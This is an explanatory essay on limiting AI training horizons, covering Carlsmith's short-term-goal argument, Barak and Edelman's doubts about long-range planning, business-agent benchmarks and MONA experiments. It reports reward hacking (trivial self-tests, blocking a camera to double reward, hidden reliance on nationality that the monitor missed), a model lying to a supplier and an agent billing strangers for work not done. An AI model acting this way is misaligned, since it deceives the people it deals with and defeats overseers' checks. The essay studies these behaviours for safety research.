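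The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler proposed a looser arrangement called comprehensive AI services. Ought places it between judging the work and training on outcomes, because each service has a clear role but learns its own job from results. In the product launch, one service might set prices and learn from a week's sales, while another answers support requests and learns from whether customers write back. No service would learn from the whole year's results. The company gives up some safety within each service but can use real outcomes wherever they arrive quickly.

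### An AI that earns a billion dollars for a short-term reward

On 1 December 2023, Carlsmith published *How useful for alignment-relevant work are AIs with short-term goals?*, a section of *Scheming AIs* also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that AI labs already use short training episodes to get behaviour that takes account of the distant future. When a lab trains a chat model to refuse to help someone build a bomb, it wants the model to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years, but it doesn't wait ten years to give the reward.

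Refusing is easier than steering events toward a particular result, so Carlsmith also imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. Her AI can find a workable plan and good next steps as circumstances change, but it aims only for the reward she gives for the plan or step it has just proposed. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a series of separate agents, each concerned only with its own brief moment. If the user can recognise a good next step when she sees one, each agent's best way to earn its reward is to propose a step that actually brings her closer to the money. She follows the steps for a year and becomes a billionaire, even though the AI never had that goal.

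This approach depends mostly on her ability to recognise good steps. She has to see that a step will work and that it is legal and ethical, though she couldn't have thought of it herself. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can persuade her to reward plans that won't work, she gets plans that look good and fail, which is much better than getting plans for an AI takeover. But failed plans still hurt her ability to compete, and a rival that had trained on actual profits might have avoided them.

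The example also works only if the AI can't seize control of the reward process, which would be the quickest way to get the reward, and if its goals are in fact short-term. Carlsmith concedes that developers may not have enough control over their systems' goals to ensure this. He also agrees that someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term optimiser, and that the approach may not be competitive with training directly on long-run outcomes. So the example shows how an AI with short-term goals could achieve something large over a year, but not that it would achieve as much as its rivals.

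Carlsmith was mainly interested in whether such systems could help with safety research, where the assumption about recognising good work is more plausible. An AI could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs or try to break into a test system, and people could check much of this work fairly soon. He is less sure about tasks too hard for people to supervise. The usual example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, who thinks safety may require something like steerable nanotechnology.

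### Whether the foresight has only moved

Someone in Carlsmith's story must have thought hard about the whole year, because the user couldn't have found the plan herself and a plan is unlikely to make a billion dollars by accident. The main conceptual objection to short-horizon agents is that they only move long-range thinking into the judge or the way the parts fit together, rather than removing it. The agent won't be competitive unless that thinking is powerful, and if it is powerful, it may be dangerous there too.

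Carlsmith agrees that his imagined AI thinks about the long term, but he replies that it does so only to earn the reward for the current step. It therefore produces only the kind of long-range planning that the user approves of. It would add a secret bank account to the plan only if that made this week's proposal score higher. An AI that wanted the billion dollars for itself would have a reason to hide the account and wait.

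Lindner gave a similar reply about foresight in the evaluator. Filan had imagined an AI that happens to make a slightly intoxicating chemical, which puts the person evaluating it in a good mood. If the evaluator has already inhaled it, she will probably give a high score. But if she first watches a simulation in which she inhales the chemical and then approves of everything, she has good reason to be suspicious. Moving the forecast from the agent to a process it doesn't control can make the same prediction safer, provided the evaluator sees how the result comes about and not just the result.

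Sometimes the manager can't see how a proposal will achieve its result. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a second optimiser, which could be a program, a company or a person with instructions. In the product launch, the agent might suggest hiring an outside marketing system and paying it according to the year's sales. The manager can correctly predict that sales will rise without knowing how the system will raise them. If she approves, she has a year-long optimiser working for her, though nobody trained her agent on anything later than the current week. Lindner replied that an overseer who does this has pulled the outcome reward forward into her approval. He called this the key problem in designing approval feedback and said he had no general solution. She could refuse to approve new optimisers, but Filan pointed out that a great many things are optimisers, and that even talking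 to your friends is a bit like making one.

The opposite worry is that the judge isn't good enough. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. Amplification is supposed to let them instead break the argument into smaller and smaller questions until they can check each one with help from earlier versions of the AI.

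Yudkowsky doubted that the parts of this plan would work together, writing in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answers tended to settle one difficulty while making others worse. The choice between imitation and reward is an example. The commenter who counted the team of 2ⁿ − 1 people thought the method was safe if each new agent imitates the team's answers, but unsafe if it tries to get the highest score from the team. Christiano and colleagues, however, expect that many important applications will need the scoring version. Lindner's hopes for an agent that far surpasses its judge also depend on scoring, because an agent that copied him would propose only research he could have thought of himself. But an agent that searches for high-scoring proposals can find bad ones that he likes, as well as ones he would never have invented.

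Even a fairly weak judge may be enough to compete in work where nobody has much outcome data. A rival has almost no outcomes to train on for thirty-year policies, but it may have plenty for product launches if it sells software to thousands of companies and can see how each launch went.

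## The case that long-range planning gives little advantage

Even a company with years of results to train on may gain little from them if the distant future is too unpredictable for skill to matter much. Barak and Edelman make this case in the essay that prompted Christiano's comment about repairs. They accept that AI will outperform people in many technical and creative fields, and that someone may build an AI that plans over years. But they doubt that such an AI would beat people who have good short-term AI to help them.

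In this argument, a short-term goal is to make something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a scientific paper or a design for a bridge. The bridge design counts as short-term even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

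Barak and Edelman think an AI with long-term goals would face people who use AI to write code, find security holes and simulate decisions, whereas stories about AI taking over usually set it against people as they are now. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run by AI at every level. For the second firm to dominate, AI with long-term goals would have to be so much more useful that any company without it was at a severe disadvantage. This is close to the question of how much capability AI loses when it is trained with a short feedback horizon, although Barak and Edelman sort AI systems mainly by their goals and only partly by their training.

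They also hope engineers could take useful short-term parts out of a long-term AI, so that a rival's lead from building one wouldn't last. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which borrowed ideas from the self-taught AlphaZero. It later beat programs of AlphaZero's type without using reinforcement learning. Christiano didn't find the example convincing, and Barak agreed that the question was wide open.

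### Why distance makes skill matter less

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with a figure they call a cartoon, which sketches how well anyone could predict events at a given distance into the future and how much skill or data that would take. Predictions become less accurate as the distance grows. The skill needed rises at first, because forecasting next week is harder than forecasting tomorrow. But at some distance the system becomes so unpredictable that a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model, and the skill needed falls again. Their main example is weather, where large numerical models are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks and lose their advantage over simpler methods beyond that. They expect companies and countries to be similar, because so many people are reacting to one another.

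The textbook mathematics of chaos shows how quickly the returns can shrink. Suppose small forecasting errors double every d days, and the first measurements are off by a fraction ε of the error that would make the forecast useless. The forecast then stays useful for about

d × log₂(1/ε)

days. With errors doubling every two days and a starting error of 1%, that is about 13 days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds less than a week. Barak and Edelman don't claim that economies are chaotic in this strict sense, so the formula illustrates their argument but doesn't prove it.

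### An AI adviser or an AI chief executive

In one thought experiment, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some of its own. It has to explain each suggestion in terms of a measure people understand, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. People then decide and evaluate the results. An AI chief executive would instead choose a whole strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess, and the company would have to follow it on trust.

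Barak and Edelman think the adviser is plausible, but they expect AI engineers to be more useful, since AI is best at optimising once somebody has set the overall strategy. They doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive, because people disagree about how good even human ones are. Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, and people still dispute Jack Welch's record. They can't rule out that an AI might have superb instincts it couldn't explain, but they think a great executive's instinct is often about which measure matters most, such as putting market share ahead of profit. If so, a person could make that choice and leave much of the rest to short-term AI.

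Barak made the idea more precise in a reply to a commenter, suggesting that a strategy is purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures can explain why it is good. A chess player can give up a queen for an advantage that appears much later, whereas a company that gives up profit for growth still has to make measurable progress on growth. On this definition, a developer with a short feedback horizon loses only the purely long-term strategies, provided she has picked the right measures. The maintenance agent's proposal to split a trouble-free part of the product into four would be one of these, because it improved nothing that anyone measured until the new requests came in.

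### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which reports the Swedish army entrance exam scores of men in elite occupations. The first five rows are the jobs Barak and Edelman consider long-range.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
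| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. If processing a lot of information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of large companies average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the 80th percentile.

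The scores show that Swedish companies don't choose their leaders mainly for this kind of ability, but they are much weaker evidence about how much a sitting leader would gain from having more of it. Chief executives of larger companies tend to have higher scores. One commenter cited another study of the same Swedish data, which found that executives with higher scores earned more and ran companies with more assets, though the effect wasn't very large.

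Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. He wrote that competent executives are quite smart, and that they also rely on long experience and on abilities that a single test measures poorly. He took their high pay as some evidence that ability matters a lot. Barak and Edelman argue instead that, with so much money at stake, companies would already be hiring cleverer people if it helped. Both arguments assume that boards can tell good executives from bad ones, which Barak and Edelman doubt.

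Another reader rejected the table's division of jobs into long-range and short-range. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it wasn't obvious that the route would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Good software engineers plan a program's structure early, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If this reader is right, the table may not compare long-range with short-range work at all.

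The scores also can't show how an AI would do, because they cover only the human range. Unlike anyone in the table, an AI executive might have studied thousands of companies, and army examinations don't measure that kind of knowledge.

### Where more skill would still pay

One commenter agreed that prediction gets harder with distance but thought the figure showed the wrong quantity peaking. Finding a good rule of thumb for a chaotic system also takes skill, so the skill needed to forecast as well as possible probably keeps rising with distance, while the benefit of being more skilled than somebody else rises and then falls. A fair forecaster and an excellent one will both do well on tomorrow's sales and badly on sales in ten years, and the gap between them is widest somewhere in the middle. Most of Barak and Edelman's conclusion still holds, but the range at which extra skill helps most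 could shift, since their own weather data show that forecasts have improved a lot with better technology.

A second commenter objected to treating economies like the weather. In a system that stays within fixed bounds, the effect of today's conditions eventually disappears. Wealth and technology are far from their bounds, so an early lead can persist and grow. Nobody can forecast a company's sales for one week 20 years from now, but a company that grows by 12% a year for those 20 years will end up 43% larger than one that started at the same size and grew by 10%.

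Barak replied that the long-run trend is predictable, but a fairly simple rule captures it best, because the rest is noise and complicated rules are generally more sensitive to it. The commenter answered that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to the fast ones that would cause them.

Compounding alone doesn't favour a long feedback horizon. The faster company might get its extra two points of growth from small weekly improvements to its code and prices, which agents trained on quick results could make. A long horizon helps when the growth comes from decisions that look no better than the alternatives for months or years.

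Barak also thought that people would trust an AI leader only if it were vastly better than a human one. The same commenter saw no reason why it couldn't be, since evolution is unlikely to have brought people close to the best possible performance. The AI could also work through a human front, and plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

Other replies concerned safety more than performance. One commenter wrote that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones, such as breaking into as many computers as it could. Barak expected defenders to have AI tools too, so attackers wouldn't necessarily gain, and he pointed out that people can check fairly easily whether a hack works. Checking is harder in other areas, and the commenter who raised compounding asked how anyone would verify that a defence against biological attack is foolproof. If short plans can do serious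 damage, limiting the feedback horizon gives less protection, however little it reduces performance.

Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI's comparative advantage will probably be in short, well-defined decisions, but he still expected repairs to lengthen horizons.

### A simulated year in business

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents on running small businesses, which is closer to a chief executive's work than coding is. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), language models managed a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" from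 which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the company's original benchmark. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, and moves stock from storage to the machine. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Sales depend on price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

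Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol was second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. The best score has been growing by about $822 a month.

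Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model earns about a quarter of that. The estimate isn't an average from people who played out the year, so it doesn't show how a typical shopkeeper would do.

The remaining gap may not be evidence against Barak and Edelman. A better manager could apparently earn four times as much over a year, but the earnings don't seem to depend on elaborate long-range strategy. Andon Labs found that the top models kept working at a steady rate all year and got good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. A model can see a supplier's price the same day, and it could learn to bargain from short exercises. Working steadily for a year is harder to practise in short exercises, but it doesn't require foresight about the distant future.

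Some of the misconduct was short-range too. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie got Opus 5.5 a lower price within a single exchange. Andon Labs reported that GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, never lied, so misconduct wasn't necessary to score well.

General ability was a poor guide to profit in at least one case. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.1 made $5,422, about a third of Astra's total. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that success in business depends on something other than raw information processing, but two models are too few to show it, and differences in training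 could explain the result equally well.

These scores also don't show what the models were trained on, and a model can do well over a simulated year without having trained on year-long outcomes. The simulated year lasts only as long as the model takes to work through 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a developer could train on whole simulated years without waiting real ones. Good results on the benchmark are therefore evidence about how well models handle long tasks, but they don't show whether a longer feedback horizon would have produced better results.

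### Real shops and real money

AI agents have done much worse with real businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop, reasoning that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human help. The shop did better in a second phase. But as the software company IntuitionLabs points out, Anthropic had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped.

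By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs staff to restock the machines and help with orders. One machine that Andon Labs had helped set up went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI into giving away all the stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of a shop with no customers and quickly mounting losses. A Stockholm café started better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that article covers only about two weeks.

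Two trials in late 2026 gave AI agents money and let them choose their own businesses. In one, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None made any money. One sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another chose to sit idle for over 40 hours in a row.

The second trial was Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, 77 hours and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales but spent only $65 per business on advertising. Fable's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203.

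Most new businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, whoever ran them. Over so short a period, advertising that might bring in customers next month counts only as a cost, so the agent that spends least scores best. Training agents on this measure would teach them not to invest. The ranking is a small example of how measuring outcomes over a short period can mislead, and of why an overseer's advance judgment might do better over the same three days.

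None of these trials tests Barak and Edelman's main claim. A test would have to compare two similar companies over several years, one led by a human using short-horizon AI and the other run by an agent trained on long-run results. The failures so far have been more basic, such as giving away stock and billing strangers, and better short-range training might fix them.

### Which kinds of work would lose most

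If the argument is right for some kinds of work and wrong for others, a short horizon will reduce capability unevenly. The loss is small where people can judge the product straight away, as with a bug fix that has good tests. It may also be small where the result depends mostly on chance, as with a company's market value in ten years, because training on such results would mostly teach the agent noise. The loss should be largest for work whose results take weeks or a few years, are partly predictable, and don't show up in any early measurement. Writing software that has low maintenance costs over two years is probably an example.

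Late results that are nearly random one at a time can still reveal a small advantage if a company has enough of them, just as an insurer that can't predict which driver will crash can learn a great deal from a million drivers. Suppose one way of launching products succeeds 50% of the time and another 52%. A company would need about 5,000 launches of each kind before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. No single business launches that many products, but a firm that serves thousands of businesses might see that many.

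One reader of the essay remarked that an AI needs to find only one case where elaborate long-range strategy brings a large advantage. A developer likewise needs only one such case to have a reason to lengthen the training horizon. It could keep short horizons for most of its products, with almost no loss, and train on long-delayed results only in the one or two markets where that brings a large advantage. The average loss of capability across all work would then be small, but companies in those markets would resist a limit on horizons much harder than that average would lead one to expect.

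## How much performance a shorter horizon loses

A company that is thinking of lengthening the horizon in one market needs to know how much better its agent would become. The best evidence so far comes from a few theorems and small experiments on MONA, in which training looks at each step for the action that maximises

rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for what the action achieves immediately, and aₜ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary training adds all the discounted later rewards to rₜ. MONA replaces those later rewards with one number that the overseer chooses without seeing them. On a long task rₜ is often zero until the end, as Lindner explained to Filan, so most of the training signal comes from approval. The performance a developer gives up therefore depends on how well aₜ stands in for the rewards it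 replaces.

The overseer can take a long time to decide on that score, because she doesn't have to give it while the agent is working. Farquhar and colleagues allow for tournaments and entire research projects to help her decide. She shouldn't base the score on what actually happened after the agent acted.

A developer can also go part of the way back to ordinary training. If the agent optimises over k steps beyond the current one, the target becomes

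rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏrₜ₊ₖ + aₜ₊ₖ₊₁

Training now uses real rewards inside the window and approval for everything after it. When the window reaches the end of the episode, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, a longer window makes the agent more capable but also gives it more scope for multi-step reward hacking.

### What good approval can achieve

Suppose the maintenance agent can either patch a slow component or restructure it. The patch saves $2,000 this week, and the best possible engineer could then save another $10,000. Restructuring saves nothing this week, but the best possible engineer could then save $15,000. An overseer who knows these figures gives the patch an approval of $10,000 and restructuring an approval of $15,000. Adding this week's savings brings the totals to $12,000 and $15,000, so the agent restructures. An agent trained on two years of real savings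 would do the same.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If approval always equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the whole task, so a one-step horizon doesn't have to reduce performance. The proof uses the standard reinforcement learning result that an agent acts optimally overall if it always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best achievable future reward.

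But perfect approval may not protect anything either, because "best" here means best at collecting the measured reward. If the agent can tamper with the log that records the savings, the best policy may well do so, and perfect approval would then reward the steps that prepare for the tampering. Filan noted that with this kind of approval, MONA does the same thing as ordinary training.

Another theorem covers a real engineer rather than the best possible one. Here, approval equals what she would go on to earn if she took over after the agent's action. Suppose she always patches, which earns 2 now and 10 later. She would never have thought of restructuring, but she could earn 13 later if she were given the restructured product. Restructuring therefore totals 13 and patching 12, so the agent restructures and does better than she would have. It never does worse than her on average, because it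 could always have made the choice she would have made. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas an agent that copies her makes no improvement.

The guarantee holds only if the overseer's estimates are right. If she expects to save 13 after the restructuring but would save only 8, the agent gives up the 12 from patching for 8. The theorem also doesn't establish how much better than her the agent will do. She scores the first move of a plan by what she could do after it, so she undervalues plans that need several more unusual moves. If she could get only 9 out of the restructured product, the agent would keep patching, even though a better engineer could have got 15. This kind of approval loses the most performance on plans that the overseer could neither have started nor finished.

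### When a longer window does worse

A longer window doesn't always help unless it covers the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a choice between two paths, for which Lindner gave Filan approximate rewards. The upper path gives +1, then −10, then +100, and the lower path gives −1, then +10, then −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead therefore chooses the upper path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the lower one.

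| Steps the agent counts | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The upper path could be a redesign that pleases customers on the day it ships, breaks their other software for a month, and then cuts costs for two years. The lower path could be a rushed feature that annoys people at first, sells well for a month, and leaves code that nobody can maintain. An agent trained on same-day results picks the redesign by luck, while one trained on a month's results picks the feature.

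So a company that lengthens its feedback horizon from a day to a month could pay for the extra data and get a worse agent. Farquhar and colleagues still think that longer horizons usually add capability. Lindner said that to prove this, they would have had to assume that plans with terrible long-run results rarely look good at the start, and they never found a set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each period's reward is usually close to the previous one, which would make later measurements nearly always better guides than earlier ones. This assumption seems reasonable for maintenance costs, but less so for a product launch that begins with a burst of curiosity. Without a general rule, we need experiments to measure how much performance a short horizon loses.

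### Coding and loan decisions

In their two experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first. Both experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model from 2024.

In the coding experiment, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and had a separate set of reliable tests for each problem. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

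Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about counting items in a list, it might test only that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns zero. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on the reliable tests. Averaged over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. A company that compared the two agents by measured reward would have wrongly concluded that the short horizon reduced performance.

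Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team didn't try scoring tests on correctness alone. MONA's advantage may therefore have depended partly on the scoring model judging tests slightly better than its instructions required. Lindner considers that realistic, because a person would also find it odd to see the same empty-list test every time.

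In the loan experiment, the agent summarised a fictional application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" answer every time, while comparing the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

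The MONA agent scored about that much. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so its decisions still depended on nationality. The only reward MONA lost here came from discrimination the designers had tried to prevent.

The loan experiment also shows how a short horizon could hurt honest work. Nothing rewarded the MONA agent for writing a summary that would be useful in the next step. It wrote useful summaries anyway, probably because each application had only five to ten relevant facts and it could repeat them all. Lindner expected performance to drop if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short, unless the overseer also scored whether the summary contained what the decision needed. A software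 project that lasts months has many steps that rely on information passed on from earlier ones. Ordinary training can reinforce the notes and preparations that improved the final result, but under MONA somebody has to think of rewarding them.

### Failure, success and hacking in a small grid

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, for up to 50 moves. The designers want it to push in just one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one move to all 50. For approval, they calculated how much reward a well-behaved expert would go on to earn from each position, then added random errors to imitate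 an imperfect overseer.

An agent that optimised one move ahead did the task as intended when approval was accurate. When approval was noisy, the agent tended to fail at the shortest horizons, do the task properly at medium ones, and block the camera at long ones. Lindner put the safe range at roughly five to fifteen moves.

Worse approval narrows this range by raising its lower end, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. The horizon at which hacking begins hardly changes, since it depends on how many moves the hack takes. If the overseer were bad enough, the agent would need a longer horizon to be competent than to hack, and no horizon would be both safe and useful.

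The researchers also tried removing approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacks better than an agent with very noisy approval. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and longer horizons stayed safe. A company can't rely on longer horizons being safe, because it won't know how many steps its agent's easiest hack takes.

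Lindner was surprised by how little harm the noise did. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes aren't random like this. An engineer who undervalues restructuring will make that mistake every time, so collecting more of her scores won't cancel it out. Lindner agreed that such biases could be more harmful, especially if they happened to reward preparations for a hack, though he thought that unlikely.

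### Replacing perfect approval with a learned judge

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath (2026), an independent researcher, used the published code for the grid and tried replacing the perfect approval with approval that a program had learned from examples. He first confirmed the original contrast from the data that MONA's designers had released, but he didn't repeat their training at full length.

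| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

His learned judge used two simple statistical models. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two estimates. The best version learned from 512 examples. The agent never hacked, but it rarely finished the job.

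The 88-point gap in task success is not a reliable measure of the performance lost to learned approval, because that agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath attributes the failures mainly to too little training. He also warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the perfect safety score may be as uninformative as the poor task score. With more training, the agent could have become competent or learned to hack.

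None of these experiments measures how much performance a short horizon loses on work that takes months. Two of them have two steps, and the third has at most 50 moves on a tiny board. Lindner said that the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration, but the language-model agents of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to improve them much. By 2025 he expected such a demonstration to be much easier. He recommended choosing a task for which people want the best possible agent and looking for the best way to apply MONA to it.

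### How much approval should depend on results

A developer who finds the loss too large can make approval depend more on real outcomes, but the agent then has more to gain from hacks again. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. For the maintenance agent, they would be:

1. The engineer asks whether a change would help if she had to finish the job herself. She won't approve plans that she couldn't complete.
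2. She predicts how useful the change will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. She can now approve plans that she understands but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of this kind.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, with the risk already described that it rewards a trick.
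4. She finishes the job herself in an accurate simulation and scores the result. This rules out hacks that she would almost never carry out, but the agent can nudge her into completing one without noticing.
5. The agent finishes the job in the simulation. The only hacks this prevents are those that depend on something the simulation leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the job in the real world and the engineer scores what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

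In the loan experiment, the researchers tested something close to the fourth option. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result was used as the summary's approval score. The agent still optimised only one step, but it soon learned to influence the copy's decisions according to nationality, because the approval score now contained the outcome.

Judging actions by their results can help with other problems, though. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed RLHS, a method in which people see a simulated outcome of an AI's action before they score it. It addresses sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, even within a single answer. People who have seen the results of flattering advice are less likely to reward it. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer to handle such single-step problems in other ways, because feedback with hindsight gives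 the agent an incentive to set up multi-step hacks.

AlphaGo's Move 37 illustrates what a developer might lose by keeping results out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have found the move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Filan thought this depended on who scored the moves. A 5-dan amateur, who is strong but much weaker than a professional, would probably have scored Move 37 low, but a top professional in March 2016 might have scored it high.

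Go makes the loss from a shorter horizon look as large as possible, because the rules define winning perfectly. Any strange move that wins more games is a good move. But when a strange business plan produces high measured profits, people can't always tell whether it is brilliant or has put the company in a situation where its measurements are no longer reliable.

Filan's proposed experiment would measure the loss by training a Go program on the approval of a judge, a second program that plays like a 5-dan amateur. Researchers could see how much stronger than the judge the program became, then give the judge a few moves of look-ahead and see how much of the remaining gap that closed. MONA's theorem predicts only that the program would play at least as well as the judge, provided the judge estimated its own chances correctly. Lindner thought that with a good enough approval signal the program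 might become significantly superhuman, but would still miss some exceptional moves.

He didn't think the experiment would be very hard, since open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, but Filan noted that they need a lot of computing power. The result would probably overstate the loss for most businesses, because a Go program can play millions of games to the end and few businesses have nearly that many results to learn from.

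### Who has to make the predictions

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that scoring an agent's actions by their predicted results is a serious handicap. In ordinary training, the supervisor only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which of its actions led to it. If she scores actions by their predicted results instead, she has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to learn, so she may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

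The same problem comes up in small jobs. If an agent emails a customer, ordinary training can score the agent after the reply arrives. An overseer who gives approval has to judge the email straight away.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to predict long-run effects anyway, since nobody can wait 100 years to score an action. He preferred to leave this to people, with help from the agent, because they couldn't yet trust the agent to choose what they would consider good. He also thought the safety benefit was large, because a small mistake in a reward can give disastrous behaviour a high score, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles, which a person scoring each action would not have approved of.

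Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch the agent's whole run and then score each action. This would recover much of the missing information, but Ngo answered that it would also bring back the danger. If ten actions together mislead the overseer about how well things turned out, she will approve of all ten. Ngo was right, and MONA's rule against using observed results avoids the problem. But a developer who relies on that rule for safety can't also claim the performance gained by scoring actions with later results.

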